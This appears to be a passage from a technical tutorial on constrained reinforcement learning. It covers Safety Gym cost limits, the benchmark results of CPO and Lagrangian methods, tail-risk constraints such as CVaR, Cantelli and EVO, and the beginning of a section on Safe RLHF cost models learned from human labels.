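Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, and the 18 at levels 1 and 2 are for testing constrained algorithms. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one safe path.

At each step, the environment returns a reward and puts the costs in a separate record. By default, a cost is 1 if the robot does the unsafe thing on that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can run in Safety Gym without changes because it never reads the cost record.

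### Who chooses the constraint

Safety Gym supplies three of the five things a constraint needs: a cost function, the start states and episodes, and a measurement of the cost at every step. Ray and colleagues let the algorithm determine the constraint function, which turns step costs into the quantity to be limited, and let the human designer choose the limit.

These choices can change the verdict on the same behaviour. Suppose that in an average episode of 1,000 steps, a robot spends 20 steps inside hazards and touches a vase on 10 steps, 5 of them while it is also inside a hazard. Safety Gym supplies a separate cost for each kind of object, and a designer can combine them in several ways:

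| What the designer counts | Cost return | Within a limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of both costs | 30 | No |
| Steps with at least one unsafe interaction | 25 | Yes |
| Hazards only | 20 | Yes |

For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues counted the steps in each episode with at least one unsafe interaction, without discounting, and limited the average count to d = 25. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot may behave unsafely on one step in forty on average. The limit was the same in all 18 environments, although level 2 has far more objects to avoid.

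This rule combines all the safety requirements into one constraint. A step inside a hazard (a painted circle) counts as much as a collision with a moving object, so a robot can make up for ten extra collisions by spending ten fewer steps in hazards. A designer who considers collisions worse could set a separate limit for them, because Safety Gym also provides each cost separately.

Later researchers have kept similar step costs but changed the limit. *SHAPO* (2026) uses a limit of 10 on two of the original tasks. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is usually run with a limit of 25. *SGPC* (2026) also tests limits of 15 and 5 there, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 on level-2 tasks. A policy that averages 12 unsafe steps per episode would be feasible at 25 and 15 but infeasible at 10, 5 and 0.

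A stricter limit usually reduces the reward, and each further tightening reduces it by more. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors. The method adapted to each limit on every task, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. This is to be expected from the earlier duality result, since the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit.

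### Objects that the robot may hit at no cost

Two level-1 tasks contain an object that the constraint doesn't cover. Goal1 has one vase, and Push1 has one pillar. Ray and colleagues state that the robot isn't penalised for hitting either. At level 2, the vases in Goal2 and the pillars in Push2 do have a cost.

A robot in Goal1 could avoid every hazard but drive into the vase on 100 steps of each episode. Its cost return would be 0, which satisfies even a limit of zero. Under the level-2 cost function, the same contacts would give a cost return of 100, four times the limit of 25. The two returns differ only because the designer chose to count vase contacts as a cost at level 2.

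The constraint doesn't cover an object just because the robot can sense it. Safety Gym can give a robot distance readings for each kind of object, and Lim and Yoo's 2026 version of the Goal task includes 16 for vases alone. A policy can use these readings to steer around a vase, but training encourages this only if contact affects the reward or the cost.

The reward sometimes discourages collisions by accident. In Push1, a pillar blocks the way, so a robot that keeps driving into it loses time and earns less reward. The robot may therefore learn to go around the pillar even if hitting it has no assigned cost. A vase moves when pushed, so the reward does less to discourage hitting it. Tightening the limit from 25 to 5 would not help in either case, because the contacts add nothing to the cost return.

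### Cost rate as a measure of safety during training

A robot that learns in the real world can do damage before it has a good policy, so Ray and colleagues judge algorithms by their cost rate as well as by the final policy's cost. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost of a training episode was within the limit.

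Ray and colleagues count all costs, including those below the limit, because each unsafe step usually carries the same risk whether or not the episode total exceeds 25. This differs from the constrained problem itself, which ranks feasible policies by reward alone. If two training runs end with feasible policies and equal reward, Ray and colleagues prefer the one with the lower cost rate.

The cost rate can hide large differences between training runs, as they acknowledge. Two newer measures count only violations. Tomilin and colleagues calculate the average excess over the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. Belouadah and colleagues calculate how often the average cost is above the limit, leaving out the first 30 per cent of training. The table applies all three measures to invented runs of 10,000 episodes:

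| Cost per episode | Cost rate | Average excess | Violation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23.5 | 0.0235 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in the first tenth of training, then 15 | 0.0235 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Alternating between 0 and 47 | 0.0235 | 0.44 | 50% |

The cost rate is the same for all three runs. The violation frequency leaves out the part of training when the second run was dangerous. The average excess separates all three, but it would give a run with a constant cost of 24 the same score as a run with no unsafe steps. The cost rate also depends on the length of training. If the second run continued for 100,000 episodes at a cost of 15, its rate would fall to about 0.016, although the early damage would be the same.

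The differences between these measures also matter for real algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training for four constrained methods on a simulated humanoid with a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded it but barely learned the task.

Some of this cost is hard to avoid because, as Ray and colleagues point out, an algorithm without a model of the environment or a memory of past data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore recommend research on methods that have one or the other.

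### The results in 18 environments

Ray and colleagues tested TRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a simpler method from 2017), which both ignore cost. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

Rewards and costs differ in scale between environments, so the researchers divided each result by PPO's. The normalised return is the method's return divided by PPO's return. The normalised violation is

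max(0, J_C − 25) / (PPO's J_C − 25),

where J_C is the average cost per episode. For example, suppose PPO averages 125 unsafe steps in some environment, which is 100 over the limit. A method that averages 35 is 10 over the limit, so its normalised violation is 0.1.

These are the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training:

| | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
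| Normalised return | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.094 | 0.331 | 0.784 |
| Normalised violation | 1.0 | 0.026 | 1.132 | 0.018 | 0.593 |
| Normalised cost rate | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.004 | 0.265 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 to 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its return. Their violations are not zero, partly because the formula counts runs that end slightly above the limit but does not subtract anything for runs that end slightly below it. CPO kept more of the return but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost. In the example above, its violation of 0.593 would mean an average of 84 unsafe steps instead of 25.

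Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, so CPO's higher return doesn't count in its favour. Someone who treated the limit of 25 as a rough target might rank the algorithms differently.

The averages also combine results from very different robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian reached a normalised return of 0.565 with almost no violation. With Doggo, its return was 0.054 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.0, which is about the return of a robot standing still. PPO and TRPO taught Doggo to walk, but the constrained methods struggled to teach it to walk safely. CPO's violation with Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's.

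### Why CPO missed the limit

In 2017, CPO kept closer to its limits than a method with a gradually adjusted multiplier. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors in its updates and infer that the new environments are harder than those used to test CPO before.

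Such errors could keep a policy above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and CPO's prediction of the cost after an update is always 5 too low. Starting from a cost of 25, an update that should leave the cost unchanged raises it to 30. The next update should lower the cost by 5, but the same error cancels the reduction and the cost stays at 30. A Lagrangian method would also make errors, but its multiplier would keep rising while the measured cost was above 25, until the penalty was large enough to bring the cost down.

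The experiments don't isolate approximation error as the cause. Ray and colleagues left out the danger predictor used in the 2017 experiments, but this may not explain the whole difference, because CPO nearly met its limits in 2017 even without it. Their batches for Point and Car were also small, with 30 episodes each compared with about 200 for the ant in 2017, and every episode had a new layout. A run with the danger predictor and larger batches would have helped separate these explanations.

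The result also shows that a theoretical guarantee can mean little in practice. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, notes that TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of meeting its constraint, while CPO has a worst-case bound, though a very loose one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues say that Safety Gym came with only three safe-learning methods, had no complex robots such as drones or arms, and simulated contact crudely. Most recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues introduced in *Safety Gymnasium* (2023) along with a library of 16 algorithms. The benchmark includes versions of the old navigation tasks and new tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit.

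Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods there in 2026, including their own, CSPO. These are their results for three of the methods on the four navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | CPO: return, cost | CSPO: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.1, 24.0 |
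| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| CarButton | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.9, 33.3 | 0.7, 23.4 |

CPO still exceeds the limit on three of the four tasks, though by less than 3 on the two Goal tasks. It stays well within the limit on two of the speed-limit tasks, with a cost of 19.6 for the ant and 18.3 for the humanoid. These results fit the 2019 inference that navigation among obstacles is especially hard for CPO. The figures are raw scores from new implementations, so they can't be converted into the normalised scores of 2019.

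*KFCPO* (2025) reports a similar result on PointGoal, where CPO earned the highest reward but exceeded the limit with an average cost of 28.05. The paper's own method had a cost of 21.46 and earned 50 per cent more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian and 125 per cent more than PPO-Lagrangian. In the table above, however, PPO-Lagrangian came within 10 per cent of the best return. Combining scores from different papers is risky because the same baseline can perform very differently relative to other methods in each.

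The largest of these comparisons is that of Tomilin and colleagues, who tested seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. CPO was not among them. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and again used a limit of 25. The table shows how often each of five methods met the limit, and in how many of the 24 combinations of task and level it earned the highest reward among those that did:

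| Method | Met the limit | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO | 12% | 2 |

No method was best overall. P3O, which raises a penalty while the policy is over the limit, ranked first most often but exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of cases. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but often earned little reward, much as in 2019.

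Small choices can reorder such rankings. Changing one general PPO setting, unrelated to cost, raised the rewards of three methods on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that with three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average 40 per cent either side of the mean. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, tuned their settings by hand and warned that their results might not show each algorithm's best performance. The gap they found between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is an average over 54 runs per algorithm, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but better tuning might have narrowed it.

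In Safety Gym, a cost limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps. In the CRAX navigation tasks, part of the cost grows with how far the robot goes into a hazard, so a robot can spend more than 25 steps near a hazard's edge and still meet the same limit. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, even PPO, which ignores cost, ends within the limit, so any method can meet it there without learning anything about safety.

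### Does a cost function only move the problem?

Reward functions often fail because the designer forgets something or rewards the wrong thing. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning doesn't remove this problem, since the designer must write a cost function as well as a reward function, and both can contain the same kinds of mistake. If the cost function leaves out a harm, an algorithm can satisfy the constraint perfectly and still cause that harm. They summarise the objection as saying that constrained reinforcement learning "is simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where alignment means making an agent behave as its user intends.

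The vase in Goal1 is a small example of the gap the objection describes. The cost signal is the same whether or not the agent knocks the vase over, so none of the algorithms in the tables could learn from that signal to protect the vase.

A separate cost function solves one part of the problem, the trade-off between reward and harm. In OpenAI's example, the designer of a self-driving car chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty for each collision. But someone still has to define a collision, and scraping a parked car counts only if the definition includes it.

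In reply, Ray and colleagues argue that constraints are compatible with methods that learn objectives from people. Any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function, so nobody has to write the cost by hand. They also conjecture that splitting an agent's instructions into things to do and things not to do makes the safety part easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

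The first part of this reply is sound, but the objection's main point still holds, because a learned cost also needs a source of information about harm and can miss a harm just as a written one can. The claim about reuse is more interesting because it would give a practical reason to keep cost separate from reward. If one cost function serves ten tasks, people can check it much more carefully than they could check ten different rewards.

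Safety Gym's costs suggest that this will work for some harms and not for others. Hazards are off limits in the Goal, Button and Push tasks, but the cost for pressing a wrong button depends on which button is the current target. An agent that learned "pressing the left-hand button is unsafe" would be wrong as soon as that button became the target. Similarly, a rule against cutting people suits a factory robot but not a surgical one.

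### Evidence for transfer between tasks

Ray and colleagues did not test their conjecture. They proposed two experiments on transfer with Safety Gym:

1. Train an agent in one environment, then move it to another with the same task but different safety requirements, and see how quickly it adapts. Going from Goal1 to Goal2, where hitting a vase starts to cost something, would be one case.
2. Keep the safety requirements, change the task, and see whether the agent stays safe while it learns the new task.

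Both experiments test what happens to the policy while the environment still supplies the correct cost. Testing the conjecture would require learning a cost function from people on one task and checking whether it gives the right costs on another.

In work that bears on the first experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint on the hardest level of several tasks, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for constrained training. This helped on a walking task but not on Point Goal. On a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit afterwards. Girstl and colleagues got a more encouraging result when the costs moved in their mazes, described earlier, but their agent received the new costs and retrained part of its network on them.

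*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second experiment. In one of its three benchmarks, a robot arm works through a series of tasks with a coffee mug in the scene. The task changes every 2 million steps, but tipping the mug always has a cost. In the other two, the task and the speed limit stay the same while a simulated robot loses and regains a leg. Existing methods generally failed to both satisfy the constraints and remember earlier tasks. Two new methods, which discourage changes to important parts of the network, only partly solved the problem.

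The mug example shows that one cost function can make sense for several tasks, as Ray and colleagues expected. But Coursey and colleagues wrote that cost by hand, so their results don't show whether an algorithm could have learned it on the first task and applied it correctly to the rest. They do show that a reusable cost does not by itself keep an agent safe, because the policy can still break the constraint when the task changes.

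Safety Gym would suit the missing test, and Ray and colleagues recommend it for research on learned safety requirements. Researchers could learn a cost from people's judgements of Goal episodes, train a robot on Push with that cost, and use the hand-written cost to count how often the robot enters a hazard. They would need a different check for the vase in Goal1, because the hand-written cost of knocking it over is zero even though people might object.

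## Two policies with the same average cost: limits on rare, severe harm

The limit of 25 in Safety Gym applies to the average cost per episode, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 99 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1 per cent. If these policies drove delivery robots, A might scrape a kerb on every trip and B might have a serious crash on one trip in a hundred. Both average 10, so both are feasible under a limit of 25, and lowering the limit can't rule out B without also ruling out A.

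To separate them, the designer has to change the aggregation rule. The table applies five rules to the two policies:

| Rule | A | B | Which policies pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 0% | 1% | Both |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 10 | 200 | A only |
| Average of the worst 1% of episodes at most 25 | 10 | 1,000 | A only |
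| Cantelli figure for a 5% allowance at most 25 | 10 | 444 | A only |

### Limits on probability and on the worst episodes

The second rule is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25. An equivalent rule limits the value at risk, the cost that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed. B's value at risk is 0 and A's is 10, so B looks safer by this measure.

A chance constraint fits the standard constrained problem if each episode ends with a new cost of 1 when its total original cost is above 25 and 0 otherwise. The limit on the average of this new cost is 0.05. The new cost doesn't depend on how far an episode exceeds 25, so policy B would still satisfy the constraint if each crash had an original cost of a million. The constraint also gives an agent that has already passed 25 no reason to avoid further harm in that episode.

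The third and fourth rules limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. One-fifth of B's worst 5 per cent cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so their average is 200. Algorithms often calculate CVaR with a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / ε

Here C is the cost of an episode and ε is the share of episodes counted as the worst. For policy B with ε = 0.05, setting η = 25 gives 25 + 9.75 / 0.05 = 220, and setting η = 0 gives the minimum, 200. B would meet the limit of 25 only if the average covered at least the worst 40 per cent of episodes.

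The right rule depends on the type of harm. If the cost is energy and the battery holds 25 units, a robot that runs out is stranded whether it needed 26 units or 1,000, so a chance constraint fits well. The severity of a crash does matter, which favours CVaR. A company that pays for repairs over many thousands of trips might reasonably use the plain average, because A and B would cost it the same. The average is unsuitable if the crash kills someone, because avoiding a scraped kerb on the other 99 trips does not make up for a death.

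### Cantelli's inequality

Estimating a tail directly requires data about rare episodes. Cantelli's inequality avoids this by using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost. For a limit d above the mean,

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (d − μ)² ).

B has a variance of 9,900, so the inequality says that its probability of reaching 25 is at most 9,900 / 10,125, or about 98 per cent. The true probability is 1 per cent. To guarantee that at most a share ε of episodes exceeds d, a policy must satisfy

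μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

With ε = 0.05 the square root is 4.36, and B's figure is 10 + 4.36 × 99.5, or about 444.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including those with negative costs. If costs can't be negative, the mean alone gives a tighter bound for B. The probability of reaching 25 is at most 10/25, or 40 per cent, since otherwise the average would be above 10. The worst 5 per cent of episodes can't average more than 10 / 0.05 = 200, so they can't reach the earlier figure of 444.

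A test based on Cantelli's inequality can also reject a policy whose cost return is always well below the limit. Suppose a policy's cost return is 6 in half of its episodes and 14 in the other half. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, so its Cantelli figure is 27.4, which is above the limit of 25 even though no episode has a cost return above 14.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* explains that, for the same ε and limit, every policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test, and every policy that passes the CVaR test satisfies the chance constraint. The reverse is false, as B shows.

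### An earlier method based on the normal distribution

In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) also start from two policies with the same average cost and different variances. Their algorithm adds a CVaR limit to CPO's trust-region update. To make CVaR easy to calculate, they assume the episode cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.65 for the worst 12.5 per cent of episodes and 2.67 for the worst 1 per cent.

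For policy B, this approximation can be wrong in either direction:

| Share of worst episodes | True average | Normal approximation | Cantelli figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 80 | 174 | 273 |
| 5% | 200 | 215 | 444 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 275 | 1,000 |

At 1 per cent, the approximation underestimates the harm by almost three-quarters. The Cantelli figure is never too low, and at 1 per cent it is exact, because B is then the worst possible distribution with its mean and variance.

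Kim and Oh used the worst 12.5 per cent. They tested TRC on Safety Gym's Goal task and, after training it in simulation, on a real wheeled robot called a Jackal. In ten trips each, TRC hit no obstacles and earned a reward of 12.5, while CPO hit an obstacle on four trips and earned 3.2. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an earlier method that combines the same approximation with a Lagrange multiplier, also hit no obstacles, but its reward was −0.6.

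TRC didn't have to give up reward for safety here, partly because a collision ended the trip and so prevented the robot from earning more reward. Ten trips are also too few to say much about rare collisions, since a robot that crashes on a quarter of its trips still has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a crash. In the simulations, Kim and Oh calculated the reported CVaR from the mean and variance, so those figures would not fully reflect a tail heavier than the normal distribution's.

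### Canary: a limit based on mean and variance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces an algorithm called Canary, which enforces Cantelli's condition with a CPO-style update. CPO needs costs that add up step by step, but a variance depends on the square of the episode total. Canary solves this by giving each step a second cost. Without discounting, it is

c² + 2yc,

where c is the ordinary cost of the step and y is the total so far. If the costs of three steps are 2, 0 and 3, the second costs are 4, 0 and 9 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 21. They add up to 25, the square of the total cost of 5. The state has to include y, because the same action adds more to the square when the episode has already been costly.

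Canary then trains one critic for reward, one for cost and one for squared cost. Each update maximises predicted reward within the trust region, subject to a limit on the predicted mean cost and the Cantelli condition. If no policy in the region meets the limit on the mean, Canary only reduces the mean. If some policies meet that limit but none also meets the Cantelli condition, Canary moves as close to the condition as it can while keeping the mean within its limit.

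The main argument for this method is that its estimates should be less noisy when violations are rare. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 episodes, every episode uses some energy, and 1 per cent of them exceed the limit. A chance constraint gets its signal from about 10 episodes, and a CVaR limit on the worst 2 per cent gets it from about 20. The mean and variance use all 1,000. Tests on a small grid world were consistent with this. As the allowed share of violations shrank, the estimates for the other two rules became noisier relative to their size, while Canary's did not.

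This advantage disappears for policy B. Only about 10 of its 1,000 episodes have any cost, so all three rules depend on the same 10. A small batch may contain no crash, as with the braking car's rare collisions. The estimated mean and variance are then both zero, so B passes every test in the first table.

### What Canary gains and gives up

The experiments used three tasks, each with an allowance of 2 per cent:

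- EcoAnt: a four-legged robot runs forwards while its energy use stays within 150.
- PointGoal: a robot reaches targets while its cost from hazards stays within 100.
- IcyLake: an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares, and each visit to an icy square costs 1. The limit is 5.5.

The comparison included PPO, which ignores cost, and CPO with a chance constraint. It also included two methods that limit CVaR: CPPO, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and CVaR-CPO, which uses a trust region. Each entry below gives the share of episodes over the limit, the share of 30 training runs that kept to the 2 per cent allowance, and the reward, all measured over the second half of training:

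| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept to the allowance in just as many runs and earned 60 per cent more. On EcoAnt, Canary used only a tenth of its 2 per cent allowance, while CPO earned two and a half times as much with a violation rate of 3 per cent. It would be useful to test whether CPO or CVaR-CPO, given a stricter target such as 1 per cent, could meet the real allowance and still earn more than Canary.

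Poor tuning probably doesn't explain CPPO's results. CPPO was the only method whose settings the researchers tuned, and on IcyLake between 32 and 37 per cent of episodes exceeded the limit with each of the 12 combinations they tried.

None of Canary's runs on EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied the Cantelli condition. With a 2 per cent allowance, the condition requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, but the typical distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most runs still kept to the allowance because the inequality is so conservative. Assuming a normal distribution would be far too optimistic. With the mean 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, about one episode in a billion would exceed it, but on EcoAnt about one in 500 did.

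These tasks also suit Canary better than B would. The ant uses energy at every step, so each episode provides information about the cost. A robot that is usually harmless but occasionally crashes disastrously would be a harder test.

### Fitting a curve to the most costly episodes

Another approach is to model the tail itself. In extreme value theory, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, under fairly general conditions. If x is the excess over the threshold,

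P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/τ)^(−1/ξ),

where the scale τ sets the typical size of the excess and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this curve to add a safety margin to CPO. Their algorithm, EVO, takes the average cost as the threshold, fits the curve to costs above it, and reads off a margin q. The constraint becomes

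average cost + q ≤ d.

Suppose 20 out of 100 episodes cost more than the average, and the designer wants only 5 of them to exceed the limit. With τ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, a quarter of the 20 episodes exceed the average by more than q = 8. Under a limit of 25, the average cost can therefore be at most 17. A heavier tail, with ξ = 0.5, would raise q to 10 and lower the permitted average to 15.

EVO also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often during training, and it reuses data from earlier policies to get more points for the curve. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This adjustment is valid for an average but questionable for a tail, because it changes the shape of the distribution. If the new policy is half as likely to take an action that led to a crash with a cost of 1,000, the adjusted cost is 500, although the crash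 would be just as severe and only less frequent.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The average cost stayed below 25 throughout training on the speed-limit tasks. On the navigation tasks, it fell below 25 during training and stayed there. They report rewards comparable to CPO's and higher than those of WCSAC and Sauté, a method that aims for zero violations. On the PointGoal task, CPO had a higher reward than EVO but exceeded the cost limit.

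The paper describes these results as zero constraint violations, but its learning curves show average cost. Policy B would also appear to have no violations on such a graph, because its average is 10. A separate score divides the average reward by the share of episodes over the limit plus a small constant. EVO has the best score on seven of the eight tasks, and Sauté is just ahead on the eighth (0.214 against 0.213). Because the score combines reward and violations, it doesn't show how often EVO's episodes went over the limit or how much reward EVO gave up for each violation it avoided.

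The theoretical guarantee also concerns the average. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit if the margin q is at least as large as the worst-case error in CPO's prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the trust region from the 2017 experiments, the required margin exceeds the limit of 25 when the cost-advantage term ε_C is above 0.018.

The main experiments fitted the curve to 20 samples, and the fitting took only a few seconds of a 12-hour run. Policy B would need about 2,000 episodes to produce 20 crashes. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, that is a fifth of a 10-million-step run. Those crashes would also all have the same cost, so they would give little information about the chance of a worse one.

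### A limit of zero

A designer who considers B's crashes unacceptable might set the limit to zero. If costs can't be negative, an average of zero means that the probability of any cost is zero, which rules out A as well as B. A limit of zero on CVaR or on the Cantelli figure means the same thing. However, B satisfies a chance constraint that allows up to 5 per cent of episodes to have a cost above zero, while A does not.

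As in the delivery problem, no policy can have an average cost below zero, so a limit of zero on the average fails Slater's condition. The chance constraint meets the condition if some policy has a cost in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes.

Many robot policies can't meet a zero limit exactly, because they add normally distributed noise to their actions. Every action is then possible, so if any sequence of actions leads to a collision, the expected cost is above zero. The designer can remove the noise after training, but testing still can't prove that the probability of a collision is zero.

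Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that when the episode limit is close to zero, the agent in practice tends either to stop improving or to end with a cost above the limit. This happens because an episode can contain thousands of steps, which makes it hard to identify the action at fault. They instead require the expected future cost of the chosen action, Q_C(s, a), to be at most 0.1 in every state the agent visits. If the policy proposes an action with a higher predicted cost, their method makes up to 20 small corrections to the action before the agent takes it.

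With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 for a collision, this rule forbids any action that makes a collision certain within the next 228 steps. But it limits the average cost over possible outcomes. An action with a 10 per cent chance of an immediate collision, and no later cost, has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and is allowed.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

All the rules so far depend only on the total cost of each episode, not on when the unsafe steps occurred. Suppose one robot overloads its motor on 20 separate steps and another overloads it for 20 steps in a row. Both have a total cost of 20, but only the second robot might burn out its motor.

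If the motor can withstand nine consecutive overloaded steps, the designer can assign a cost of 1 whenever a run of overloaded steps reaches its tenth. The first robot then has a cost of 0 and the second has a cost of 1. The state has to include the length of the current run, as Canary's state includes the total so far, because otherwise the agent can't tell whether the next overloaded step will be the first or the tenth. The designer can limit the average number of long runs or the probability of having at least one.

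The counter also needs a rule for resetting. If a single safe step sets it back to zero, an agent can repeatedly overload the motor for nine steps and ease off for one. It would then overload the motor 90 per cent of the time and incur no cost. If the danger is heat, a better cost function would track the motor's temperature, which falls only gradually when the load is removed.

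## Safe RLHF, 2023: a cost model learned from human labels

In the robot tasks, a program could compute the cost, for example by checking whether the robot was inside a hazard. No formula can check whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. People can usually tell, but a language model writes too many answers during training for people to read them all. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model to predict them. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University learned a cost this way in *Safe RLHF* (2023) and set a limit on it.

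### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the corresponding decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete answer is one episode.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better answer a higher score. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities:

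P(people prefer A to B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The reward model is trained so that its scores make the observed choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model keeps the language model from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

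An annotator who can express only one preference has to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness, and another annotator may decide differently. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe is helpful in the narrow sense that it answers the question, but it is also extremely harmful.

### Two kinds of judgement

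*BeaverTails* is a dataset from the same research group, and Dai and colleagues followed its annotation method. It has two stages:

1. An annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The pair gets the label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. The annotator ranks several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers always rank above harmful ones for harmlessness.

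The label applies to the question and answer together, so a sensible reply to a dangerous question can be labelled safe. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labels for 99,734 different pairs, and about 362,000 comparisons for each of the two qualities.

The 14 categories determine what counts as a cost, as the list of hazards and vases did in Safety Gym. One category is "controversial topics, politics", which many people would not count as harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the list may leave out some harms and that their 70 annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

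Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. They built both from LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number.

### Why rankings can't locate the limit

Suppose a cost model assigns costs of −2, 1 and 4 to three answers. Adding 5 to each gives 3, 6 and 9. The differences between the costs stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities do too, and the rankings fit both sets of costs equally well. But under a limit of 0, one answer is acceptable with the first set of costs and none is with the second.

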